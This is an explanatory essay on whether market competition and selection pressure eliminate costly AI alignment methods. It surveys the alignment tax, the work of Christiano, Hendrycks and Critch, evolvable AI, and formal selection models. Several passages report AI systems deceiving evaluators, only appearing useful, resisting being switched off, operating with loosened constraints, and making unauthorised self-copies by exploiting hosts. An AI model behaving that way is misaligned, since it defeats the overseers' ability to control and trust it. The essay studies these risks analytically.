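# Does competition rule out costly AI alignment methods? The selection-pressure argument and its premises

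## What does the argument say?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their overseers intend, or at least not work against them. An alignment method is a technique for doing this, such as extra training on human feedback or a second program that checks a model's output before anyone acts on it. Such methods usually take computing power or staff time, or make the finished system slower or less capable. Some researchers hold that a method with a real drawback of this kind cannot solve the alignment problem, however well it works on the systems that have it, because developers who leave it out will overtake those who use it.

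Suppose two companies train language models of about equal ability and sell access to them. Company A adds a safety method in which its model writes two answers to every request and a checking program passes on the safer one. Company B sends out the first answer. A pays for about twice as much computing per answer as B, and its customers wait longer. Suppose also that A's method lowers the chance of a disaster, but customers can't see any difference on an ordinary day. Some of them will move to B, which is cheaper and faster. B then has more money to spend on its next model, which gives it an advantage the following year too. If A can't find enough customers who will pay extra for the method, it has to drop the method or shrink, and either way most people end up using AI without it.

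Something like this may have happened with image generators. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote it, recounts that OpenAI launched its DALL·E 2 models with fairly conservative safety restrictions, which made them harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, which might explain much of its adoption by itself.

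### What a safety method costs

What company A gives up by using an alignment method is usually called the *alignment tax*. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the phrase first appears in an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many alignment researchers write, counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If aligning a system removes all of its performance, the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The argument is about the wide range between these extremes.

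Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability in the finished model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, such as researchers' time and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. His main example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. He guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 had. The extra steps took about nine months the first time, and about three once the team had data and code to reuse.

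Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to match the unaligned model. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on only a tenth of its tasks, the three extra answers add 30 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent for this case, which counts the first answer too.) In a competitive market, he thinks, even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. This is a judgement about how customers behave, and he does not measure how many would leave.

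An alignment method can increase the resources needed to build a system or reduce what the finished system can do. Hubinger (2020) proposes a test for each in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead entirely. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* adds date competitiveness, which is whether the safe system can be ready as early as the unsafe one.

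A method can pass one of the two tests and fail the other, as one of Hubinger's eleven proposals shows. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with help from a model, developers train the model to imitate the answers that the pair produces, and then the person works with the improved model and the cycle repeats. At intervals a human overseer, assisted by an earlier version of the model, inspects the new one for deception. Hubinger thinks this could be training-competitive for mostly intellectual work such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. It could also fail the training test if the models are too opaque to pass inspection, because the developer would never get a finished product. It could fail the performance test because it relies on people being able to break hard problems into easier ones. If some valuable problems can be solved only by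 flashes of insight that no such breakdown can reproduce, the resulting system can't solve them, even if it was cheap to train.

Hubinger's definition of "training-competitive" is looser than the one many people use, which is that a safe system costs about as much to build as an unsafe one. Under Hubinger's definition, a team that is a year ahead could spend eleven months of its lead on safety and still qualify, while a team with no lead could spend almost no time on it. Whether a method is training-competitive then depends partly on who is using it, which makes it hard to classify a method as competitive or uncompetitive for all teams.

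Hubinger explains why alignment proposals should be competitive by starting with the option of doing nothing. A laboratory that builds no advanced AI cannot directly cause a catastrophe with it, but it leaves the world as it would have been by default, with everyone else still building. A safe system that nobody uses has much the same problem. Hubinger wants a proposal to produce a system that lowers the risk for everybody, for instance by being powerful enough to help with further alignment research.

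### Why one careful developer is not enough

Christiano argues that a developer cannot use an uncompetitive alignment technique unilaterally, and that avoiding trouble would take global coordination. He reasons that as long as nobody knows how to make safe AI as efficient as any other AI, builders have to give up some efficiency to keep reliable control of their systems, and some will give up more than others. By default, then, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who would welcome unaligned AI.

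Christiano described the same choice from the owner's point of view in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, where he used "alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. He fears a situation in which an algorithm's outputs are especially likely to make its owner money and also especially likely to lead to disaster, both for reasons the owner doesn't understand. Using the outputs can make the owner's company better but carries some probability of doom each year, while declining to use them leaves that value to competitors. He said the people who accept the trade "will be the ones who end up actually steering the course of humanity".

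It matters that the risk is spread over many years. If it were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a company that accepted it would have about an 82 percent chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe, and it would have the better business in each of those years. A catastrophe on the scale Christiano has in mind would also destroy the careful companies, so they can't hope to outlast careless rivals as they could in an industry where careless firms ruin only themselves.

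This can happen without anyone being malicious, or even doubting that the safety method works. Christiano expects people who are vaguely worried about the risk to tell themselves that if they stop, someone else will do the same thing worse. Developers already make similar arguments in public. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company added that this had not yet happened.

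### The argument in steps

Put in order, with the unstated parts filled in, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The alignment method has a cost, in money, time or capability, which rivals can avoid by leaving the method out.
2. Several developers can build comparable systems, and at least one of them is willing to leave the method out.
3. Nothing compels that developer to use it.
4. Leaving it out wins money, users or power.
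5. Selection has time to run. (Selection here means a change in the mix of developers or systems because some grow faster or last longer than others.)
6. So the most influential AI will lack the method.
7. So the method is not a solution to the alignment problem.

The first five are premises, and the claim about the most influential AI needs all of them. If only one developer could build such systems, it could bear the alignment tax without being overtaken. If an effectively enforced law applied to everyone, all developers would bear the tax and none would fall behind because of it. Since the argument needs every premise, someone who finds each one fairly likely may still think the conjunction improbable. Five independent premises at 80 percent each have about a 33 percent chance of all being true. These premises are surely not independent, since a world with many capable developers is also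 harder to regulate, so the joint probability would probably be higher than 33 percent, though it can't exceed the probability of the least likely premise.

Premise 2 requires only one developer willing to skip the costly alignment method, provided that it can keep up with the others and then expand into their markets. This holds even if the other ten laboratories out of eleven are careful. The industry's average caution therefore matters much less than the caution of the least careful developer that can build a comparable system.

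Premise 4, that leaving the method out benefits a developer, does not follow from premise 1, that the method costs something. For example, InstructGPT cost OpenAI money and months of work, but Leike reports that most of the company's customers preferred it to plain models of similar size. In human evaluations, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. A rival who had saved the expense would have had a worse product to sell. Leike warns that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. Still, anyone applying the argument to a particular method has to show both that the method costs its user something and that customers, investors or armies will reward a developer for doing without it.

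Premise 5 often goes unmentioned. Company B gains its advantage gradually, as company A loses customers and B reinvests its profits. If the systems that matter most arrive while A still has most of its business, A's caution may matter a great deal, even though A would have lost in the long run.

The last step also goes from a prediction that the most influential AI will lack a method to a judgment that the method is not a solution. This follows only if a "solution" is defined as something the most influential AI must have. Many people use the word that way, but it can be defined differently.

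### A strong form and a weak form

People make this argument in a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that any method with a lasting cost, however small, will eventually disappear from the systems that matter, because it leaves its users permanently behind. The weak form is that a higher cost makes coordination harder. Developers and governments might well agree to bear a small cost but fail to agree on a large one, so a smaller cost is better.

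Let *T* be the tax that a method imposes, and let *T*\* be the highest tax that developers will continue to accept, given their rivals, their customers and the law. The method stays in use if *T* is no greater than *T*\*. The strong form of the argument is that *T*\* is zero, at least for permanent taxes. In the weak form, *T*\* is positive but unknown, and each reduction in *T* makes the method more likely to stay in use. Someone who holds the strong form can reject a method on learning that it has a permanent 3 percent tax, whereas someone who holds the weak form also needs to know how much protection the method provides and who could be persuaded to accept the tax.

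Christiano makes the weak form of the argument. His remark about unilateral use could easily be taken for the strong form, but it leaves open what developers could do together. He also says that society will ultimately be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency to align AI reliably with human interests. The greater that loss, the harder the coordination problem, and he thinks researchers should make the problem as easy as they can.

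Christiano's target for research is much stricter than his prediction about society. He told Filan that he wants his AI to do things as effectively as any other AI, and that this is probably his biggest difference from Yudkowsky, for whom competitiveness is a much less central concern. He would still count a strategy as a success if its extra costs are sublinear, meaning that the share of resources going to alignment shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. Suppose the cost of a method grows with the square root of the resources behind a system. A system that takes 100 units of resources then needs 10 units for alignment, or 10 percent, while one that takes a million needs 1,000, or a tenth of a percent. This method would meet his target, but one that always takes 10 percent would not, even though the two need the same amount for the smaller system. This suggests a reasonable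 meaning for "lasting" in the strong form, where a lasting cost is one whose share does not shrink towards zero. Christiano has other reasons for aiming so high, including that it is hard to tell in advance how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will turn out to be.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction. "Fully competitive safety" is the ability to keep scaling AI up safely while staying level with even extremely incautious actors, which would require a very low alignment tax. "Adequately competitive safety" requires only a tax low enough, given the actual competition, that humans do not lose control of AI. Carlsmith thinks the adequate kind is enough. Nearly everyone has an incentive to avoid losing control, he notes, so a reckless developer might become more careful if it had better information about the danger, or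 if a careful developer gave it safety techniques. In the notation above, both would raise *T*\*. His own definition of solving the alignment problem doesn't require full competitiveness, and he accepts that a developer could therefore solve the problem in his sense and still be too weak, next to less cautious rivals, to prevent a catastrophe.

Even the strong form applies only to AI that has to compete. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, where no customer is comparing them with a rival product. If this work cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise the cost to 11 percent of the budget. A developer might well accept that, although the same tax would be ruinous for a product on the open market. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research has to keep pace with the capabilities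 of new models.

Which of the two forms is right affects what people should work on. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two approaches to the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. If the strong form is right, persuasion can only work temporarily, and only reducing the tax has a lasting effect. If the weak form is right, the two approaches help each other, since a developer who would refuse to give up a tenth of its computing power might agree to give up a hundredth.

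## How would competition remove a costly safety method?

In the example of the two companies, customers left A because B was cheaper and faster. Nobody had to decide that A's safety method was a bad idea, and most customers had probably never heard of it. Researchers often compare this process to natural selection. The comparison is useful because biologists have worked out which conditions natural selection requires and how to calculate its effects.

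The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population vary, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will probably meet all three. The conditions don't require genes, and the resemblance can be loose. A model trained from scratch still inherits something from an earlier model if engineers reuse that model's design and data.

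The individuals under selection can be either companies or models. Companies vary in whether they use the safety method, pass their practices on to their next product and to rivals who imitate them, and succeed by gaining revenue, users or computing power. Models vary in how developers trained them, pass on their parameters, designs and data, and succeed when people run more copies of them. A model can succeed even when its developer doesn't. For example, anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so it could keep spreading even if the company behind it closed.

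These conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them shows little about how fast a method would disappear. In slides for a course on machine-learning safety, Hendrycks describes natural selection among AIs as a matter of degree, with its intensity depending on how much competition and variation there is. Selection can't remove a method that every developer uses. If one developer leaves it out, the method can become less common because that developer grows faster, because developers who use the method fail or sell their businesses, or because they copy the more successful developer.

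### Faster growth

Let *U* be the total revenue of developers who use the method and *R* the total revenue of rivals who skip it. The users' share is *p* = *U*/(*U* + *R*), so the ratio *U*/*R* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). If the two groups grow at constant rates, and the rivals' rate is higher by *d*, this ratio shrinks by the same factor, e^(−*d*), every year. Its logarithm therefore falls by *d* each year:

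ln(*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) − *d* × *t*

Here *p*₀ is the share at the start and *p*ₜ the share after *t* years. The growth rates are continuously compounded, so for groups that grow by 15 and 20 percent a year, *d* is ln(1.20/1.15), or about 0.043.

Those rates could arise if every developer starts with revenue of 100 and costs of 80 before safety, and the careful ones also spend 5 on safety. The careful developers then make a profit of 15 and their rivals make 20. If everyone reinvests all profit, and each unit reinvested adds one unit to the next year's revenue, the careful group grows by 15 percent a year and the rivals by 20. If the careful group starts with 90 percent of the market, the ratio of its share to its rivals' share is 9. After twenty years the ratio is about 3.8, and the careful group has about 79 percent of the market.

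In this example, the careful developers increase their revenue sixteenfold and still have most of a much larger market, although their rivals' revenue grows thirty-eightfold. At these growth rates, they would take about 52 years to fall to half of the market. Thinner profits would hardly change the result, because the gap in growth depends on the size of the safety cost relative to revenue. With other costs of 94 instead of 80, the careful developers would grow 1 percent a year and their rivals 6 percent, and the careful developers' share after twenty years would be 77 percent.

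The calculation assumes a constant gap, but a gap that closes can have a very different effect. If the careful developers' safety spending starts at 5 percent of revenue but grows only with the square root of revenue, like the cost that Christiano would accept, their share never falls below about 84 percent. If the spending stays at 5 percent of revenue, their share eventually falls close to zero, which is the mathematical basis for the strong form of the argument.

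The example also has no barriers to entry or expansion. Reinvested profit always buys more growth, but in practice the careless developer may be unable to get enough chips, or contracts and software may tie A's customers to A. These obstacles would reduce *d*. But if anyone can enter the market, newcomers who never used the method will reduce the careful group's share faster than the formula predicts.

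Finally, the example assumes that nobody changes their behavior. But the careful developers could raise money from investors instead of relying on profit, or customers could leave the rivals after an accident. If a government made everyone spend the 5, *d* would fall to zero and the careful group would keep whatever share it had left. If customers preferred the safer product by enough to cover its cost, *d* would be negative and the method would spread.

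### Failure and takeover

Competition can also remove a safety method by driving the firm that uses it out of business. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) described how this kind of selection could work even if no firm knew what it was doing. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict which road travellers will still be on later, even though none of them planned the trip or changed course.

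Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average firm still ends up using less labour, because firms that happened to use less now have lower costs and survive more often. Similarly, the average level of safety in the AI industry could fall even if every company truthfully reported that it had never cut its safety spending, so surveys of developers' intentions would not detect the decline.

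By Alchian's test, a company survives if it makes a profit, even if it could make a larger one. In the growth example, the careful developers make 15 a year and are in no danger of closing. But if the rivals cut prices enough to bring everyone's revenue down from 100 to 84, with costs unchanged, the rivals would still make 4 a year while the careful developers would lose 1 a year until their reserves ran out. So a cost that a company can easily afford when prices are high may put it out of business in a price war. A company that loses money may also sell itself to a rival, which then decides whether to keep the method. If ten careful developers of equal size hold 90 percent of the market and one sells to a buyer that drops the method, the careful share falls by 9 percentage points at once, compared with only about 0.4 of a point in the first year from slower growth.

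With so few companies, luck matters a great deal. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with one player in each pair ahead the whole time by chance alone. Alchian argued that a firm's long survival proves nothing about its skill unless one knows how many firms started. For the same reason, one careless AI company's success is weak evidence that carelessness helped. A good product or a well-timed investment could easily outweigh a growth gap of five points.

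### Imitation

Developers can also drop the method while they are still financially healthy, because they see a competitor doing better without it. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common, since they can't calculate the best course and imitation spares them the decision. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, a browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

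Companies that copy a winner in this way can easily copy the wrong feature, because outsiders often can't tell which one made it successful. A company that watched Stable Diffusion overtake DALL·E 2 might decide to loosen its own content restrictions, when users were really drawn by the free download. Companies can therefore drop a safety method that wasn't holding them back because it looks like the reason they are behind, or adopt one because it looks like a reason for a competitor's success.

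Growth and imitation fit into a single equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in general form and which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives. For a trait that a developer either has or lacks, the change in its share over one year is:

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*f*ᵤ − *f*ᵣ)/*f* − *m* × *p*′

Here *f*ᵤ and *f*ᵣ are the factors by which the two groups grow, *f* is their average weighted by share, *p*′ is the share after growth, and *m* is the fraction of the careful group's business that drops the method that year. With the earlier numbers (1.15, 1.20 and a starting share of 90 percent), growth lowers the share by about 0.4 of a point in the first year. If 5 percent of the careful group's business also drops the method, imitation lowers the share by a further 4.5 points. Even if both groups grew equally fast, imitation at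 that rate would cut the share from 90 percent to about 32 percent in twenty years. The 5 percent is only an assumption, but the result suggests that an estimate of how long a method will last should start with how readily its users would give it up.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

In the argument so far, selection only removes a safety method that puts its users at a disadvantage. Hendrycks argues that selection will also favour AI systems with harmful traits, which would make matters worse for anyone relying on a safety method. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to steer it. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend anything, just as a liver fluke does not intend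 to harm the ant it infects.

He tells a story to show how this could happen. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable ones the first lacks, so on average it earns more. Companies check their agents' work at first, but after months without a correction they stop checking to save money. The agents with the loosest constraints and the least supervision spread furthest. Agents that are hard to switch off also have an advantage, because their owners are less likely to replace them.

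Hendrycks also gives a historical example. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a system learns its own rules from data, and gained performance but lost transparency. This is good evidence that developers will give up a desirable property for much better performance. It is weaker evidence that they would give up a safety method with a 5 percent cost, because the older programs were far worse at most tasks and a modest safety budget could not have closed that gap.

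This argument depends heavily on how selfishness is defined. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret. Under such a broad definition, selection for selfish AI could include people choosing a product they like that has a harmful side effect. Hendrycks's own list of traits that help an AI spread starts with being useful to its user, then only appearing useful. Selection favors whatever traits get a system copied, and as long as people do the copying, these may include traits that people want, sometimes even costly ones.

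### Selection among whole organisations

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that the pressure can operate regardless of what any single AI system is like. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It also makes little difference who is in front.

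Critch's main example is a story about companies that automate their management. Those that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate more, until a network of companies trades mostly with itself and people can no longer control it. Eventually it uses up resources that people need to survive. In one variation, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and the rest have to follow or decline. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or one company may not be enough, and that people should also try to reduce the pressure itself.

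The story may not work if the AI systems are well aligned. Shareholders and directors want to stay alive, so a system that served them would warn them where things were heading and help them negotiate with other companies. The story is more convincing if the directors themselves weaken their oversight. Suppose an automated chief executive has to consult the board before major decisions, which makes the company slower than its rivals. Each board might tell its system to consult less often, while wishing the other boards wouldn't do the same. Consultation is the costly safety method here, and competition can remove it without anyone changing the model. A cheap way of training aligned models would therefore not be enough if using them safely still took people a lot of time.

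Critch doesn't think every such process is harmful. He mentions research on historical races to the top and expects competition to work differently across industries. His stories show how a method could disappear, but they don't provide a value for *d*.

### AI that evolves

In the cases so far, people or companies decide which systems to copy. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) considers AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. Companies choosing which model to develop further are breeders. A program that copied itself from computer to computer would belong to an ecosystem.

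Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, but the three researchers think AI will be different, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help AI do so. The researchers add that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want humans to have complete, central control over AI reproduction.

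The comparison with bacteria applies only to a system that can reproduce after it escapes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can copy itself with variations that its descendants inherit, and that selection improves the copying. This meets Lewontin's conditions in one experiment. But most of the mutations were lethal, and the experimental environment ran the code and supplied the training, so the result doesn't show that a model could find and keep its own computing power.

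Researchers disagree about how close the danger is. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking, but in a separate commentary he argues that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how near AI is to a dangerous kind of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three cite experiments in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability adds to the danger. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the distinction between breeders and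 ecosystems helpful but say that regulators can't use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

The trade-off between usefulness and controllability is an alignment tax, and the breeders who would bear it are the competing developers in the earlier examples. Harris models such a case, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. Success may not increase over the generations, because a system can design successors that do worse than itself. But the population converges on the most successful designs it can reach if success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies. If deceiving human evaluators also gets a system computing power beyond what it receives for its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

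Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving the judges. This wouldn't protect a costly safety method unless the tests also measured what the method achieves. Developers who rewarded only speed and accuracy on programming tasks, for instance, would still select against anything that slowed their systems.

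## When can selection favour AI that helps people, even at a cost?

People decide which AI systems to buy, copy and shut down, so selection might protect a safety method they value. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this possibility in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks had argued that evolutionary forces would influence which AI systems spread even while people oversaw their development. Cowen wanted to see a formal model before accepting such an alarming conclusion, and suggested two things to include in it.

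One of Cowen's points was that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. For example, they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some might prefer a ruthless assistant, but Cowen doubted that everyone would, since he doesn't look for ruthlessness in the people he hires.

Cowen also argued that people can use contracts, as an employer does with an employee whose effort she can't observe directly. If AI systems are indifferent to risk, Cowen wrote, the right contract might get ideal results from them. Systems that dislike risk will shirk too much but may still do a fair amount of work, and people can stop investing in a system that does none. Such contracts make the agent bear the consequences of its actions. This would be hard to arrange for a catastrophe, because no agent can pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

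### Buyers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also argue that it matters who does the selecting. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, where people control reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection just as wolves do, but people bred many dogs for meekness and obedience and killed those that attacked them. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't show that AI will become selfish. But human selection doesn't guarantee that AI will be safe, since people also bred fighting dogs, and an army could choose its AI systems for how well they kill.

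The many people and companies that shape AI in a market want different things from it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes an objection from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that when anyone can copy and modify a model, the result looks more like an ecology than like husbandry. They add that a developer may select for docility while a platform that uses its model selects for keeping users engaged or getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers bred their crops without a central plan, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. Selection by people can still cause harm, and he gives the example of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the damage to their pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution.

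Boudry may well be right about blind evolution, but his example does little to show that a costly safety method would survive, because people did all the selecting in the cigarette market too. A safety method survives their choices only if they can recognise it and are willing to give enough in return to cover its cost. How much is enough depends on how well they recognise it, and a model can help work this out.

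### A model with people in it

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao of MIT's Sloan School of Management present a model of the kind Cowen had asked for. They measure the AI population in "instances", each a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year.

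Each instance earns resources, such as revenue and attention, that can be used to create more instances. A self-directed instance puts all of them into replication. An aligned instance uses a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people, such as public health work. "Aligned" here describes what an instance does and the resources this takes, regardless of the system's goals. An alignment method fits this description if it protects people and uses resources that could have gone to growth, in which case *c* is its alignment tax.

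The instances in a lineage share parameters, hardware and infrastructure, so a single fault or power shortage can stop all of them. In Lo and Zhao's notation, *p* is the chance of such a shared failure in any cycle. After a failure, an instance leaves *h*ₐ successors through the lineage's own efforts, and *h*ₕ more if people help to restore it. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors, and people can add a reward of *m* × *B*, where *B*, like *c*, is a fraction of *m*.

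People don't always help the right instances. They help an aligned one with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The average number of successors is then:

| | Cycle with a shared failure | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | *s* × *h*ₕ + *h*ₐ | *m*(1 − *c* + *s* × *B*) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − *s*) × *h*ₕ + *h*ₐ | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*) × *B*) |

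### When rewards cover the cost

Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, the difference between an aligned instance's chance of getting help and a self-directed one's. In a normal cycle, the aligned instance leaves *m*(*rB* − *c*) more successors than the self-directed one. After a shared failure, it leaves *r* × *h*ₕ more. Lo and Zhao's first theorem follows from these two differences.

If people can't tell the two kinds of instance apart, *s* is one half and *r* is zero. Alignment then has a cost but no advantage in either kind of cycle, so selection never favours it. Larger rewards don't change this, because self-directed instances receive them just as often.

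Selection favours full alignment if people target rewards better than chance and *rB* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward and *c* is the cost. With perfect targeting, the reward has to equal the cost or exceed it. At 80 percent accuracy, *r* is 0.6, so the reward has to be at least about 1.7 times the cost. At 55 percent accuracy, *r* is 0.1, so the reward has to be at least ten times the cost.

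Suppose alignment reduces the number of successors an instance leaves by 5 percent, people recognise alignment with 80 percent accuracy, and the reward is 10 percent. For every 100 successors that self-directed instances would leave without rewards, aligned instances leave 95 plus 8, or 103, and self-directed ones leave 100 plus 2, or 102. Alignment therefore spreads, and the growth gap *d* from the example of careful and careless developers is negative. If the reward falls to 8 percent, the totals are 101.4 and 101.6, and self-directed instances spread instead. At 55 percent accuracy, even a 50 percent reward only produces a tie, at 122.5 each, because self-directed instances receive nearly as much of it.

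The reward *B* is what the AI lineage receives from people, which can be far less than what people receive from it. Suppose an aligned lineage's public health work makes the whole economy richer, and people spend some of the gain on AI of every kind. If every lineage then grows 10 percent faster, the ratio between them is the same as before, and the lineages that skipped the work still have the resources they saved. A safety method that prevented a disaster for everyone could likewise be worth far more to the world than it cost and still disappear, because developers who left it out would be just as safe from the disaster.

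Targeting accuracy depends on how well people can classify AI systems and whether they act on those classifications. Suppose a buyer misclassifies 20 percent of systems, and rewards 90 percent of those it classifies as aligned and 10 percent of the rest. Its accuracy in Lo and Zhao's sense is 74 percent, so the reward must be about 2.1 times the cost. A buyer that classified every system correctly but chose only on price would have an accuracy of 50 percent.

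### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao's most original result is that selection can favour some alignment even when rewards don't make up for the growth it sacrifices. A shared failure hits the whole lineage at once. If people are more likely to restore aligned instances, a lineage that keeps some of them is more likely to recover, though it grows more slowly in normal cycles.

With no rewards, perfect targeting and no ability to recover without people, a fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shared failure, which wipes it out. Suppose each cycle has a 5 percent chance of a failure, and full alignment leaves a lineage 10 percent smaller after a normal cycle than a self-directed one would be. The lineage that grows fastest over many cycles is then half aligned. It is only 5 percent smaller after a normal cycle. After a failure it recovers half as many instances as a fully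 aligned lineage, but failures are rare enough that it still grows faster on average, by about 1.7 percent a cycle.

When people do better than chance but *rB* is less than *c*, the aligned share that selection favours is:

*f*\* = *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The term beginning with *p* is the value of the insurance, which rises with the chance of a failure and falls with the net cost of alignment. The last two terms reduce the result, the first to account for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake and the second to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

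Without rewards, the insurance term is *p*/*c*, and the aligned share can't exceed it. If failures come in 2 percent of cycles and alignment costs 10 percent, that limit is 20 percent. If targeting is 95 percent accurate, the share falls to about 15 percent. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can restore it, the share is under 4 percent. Even if the lineage can't restore itself, people's targeting must be more than about 86 percent accurate before selection favours any alignment.

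### How the advantage disappears

Insurance from people is worth less to a lineage that can recover by itself. In the example with 2 percent failures and a 10 percent cost, selection favours zero alignment once the lineage's own capacity reaches about a fifth of people's, however accurately people target their help. The change is more sudden if the lineage has to use its own output to recover, for instance by building backup hardware. At 95 percent accuracy and the same cost, putting 1 percent of normal output into alignment gains extra restoration equal to 9 percent of *h*ₕ. Selection switches from alignment to self-reliance as soon as putting that output into the lineage's own recovery would restore more.

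The AI population can also outgrow the help available. If people have a fixed amount of restoration to give, doubling the number of instances halves each one's share. If a lineage can restore itself only a twentieth as well as people can, selection favours zero alignment once its population has slightly more than quadrupled, even if the technology and people's accuracy haven't changed. Lo and Zhao prove that this loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Dilution matters less for software repairs, because one patch can serve every copy.

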